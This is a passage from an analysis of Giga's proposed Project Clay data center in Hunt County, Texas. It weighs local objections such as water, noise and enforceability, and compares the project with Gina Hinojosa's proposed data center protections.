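Some objections to data centers in Hunt County apply less to this one. Giga's air-cooled design should protect local wells, if it works as described. The petition against the County Road 3508 site warns of miscarriages and birth defects in animals without giving evidence. Noise is a much stronger objection, given the complaints about Giga's Brazoria County site.

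During the Hood County dispute, an industry spokesman told The Texas Tribune that data centers were committed to being "responsible and responsive neighbors". Giga has partly met that standard by publishing a page for residents, answering questions in public and promising to leave the roads in better condition than it found them. But a promise on a company's website is hard to enforce, and no agreement between Giga and the county is publicly known.

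### Does the project meet Hinojosa's priorities?

Giga linked Project Clay to Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa's priorities but left out her main demand, that Greg Abbott halt data centers by emergency order until the legislature met. She made the demand in July, the month Giga planned to start grading, saying that developers were "operating under no rules" and that the public had no say (Gina Hinojosa campaign, *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026).

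*Hinojosa Calls for Data Center Moratorium Until Abbott Convenes Legislature* (2026), from Gina Hinojosa's campaign, lists the protections she wanted lawmakers to pass. The table compares those protections and her proposed moratorium with what Giga has disclosed.

| Hinojosa's proposal | Project Clay |
|---|---|
| A moratorium until the legislature acts | Conflicts with it, since Giga is building now |
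| Union labor | Giga promises local contractors but doesn't mention unions |
| Power for local officials to negotiate or reject projects | The commissioners had no such power |
| No secrecy agreements that hide water and energy use | Giga has published estimates of both, though the 60 MW is ambiguous |
| Protection from higher utility bills | Giga says it is investing in grid upgrades but not how much |

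Project Clay comes closest to meeting the aims on water and energy disclosure. Giga may also meet the aim on utility bills, but nobody can check without knowing the cost of the upgrades and Giga's share of it. Giga can't give commissioners a legal veto, but it could have offered the county a binding agreement or waited for the county's consent.

Giga's claim is only partly fair. Its wording matches some of Hinojosa's broad aims, but the project falls short of most of her specific proposals. Bacudo reports no endorsement from Hinojosa, and Giga seems to have made the connection itself.

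In August, Gina Hinojosa dismissed Abbott's standards for data centers because "guidelines from the governor aren't laws" and asked what would happen when companies didn't comply, according to her campaign's *Hinojosa on Data Center Companies Supporting Abbott’s Data Center Plan* (2026). Hunt County has the same problem enforcing Giga's promises. If the site is louder than residents expect but stays below 85 decibels, the county will have little power to make Giga reduce the noise.
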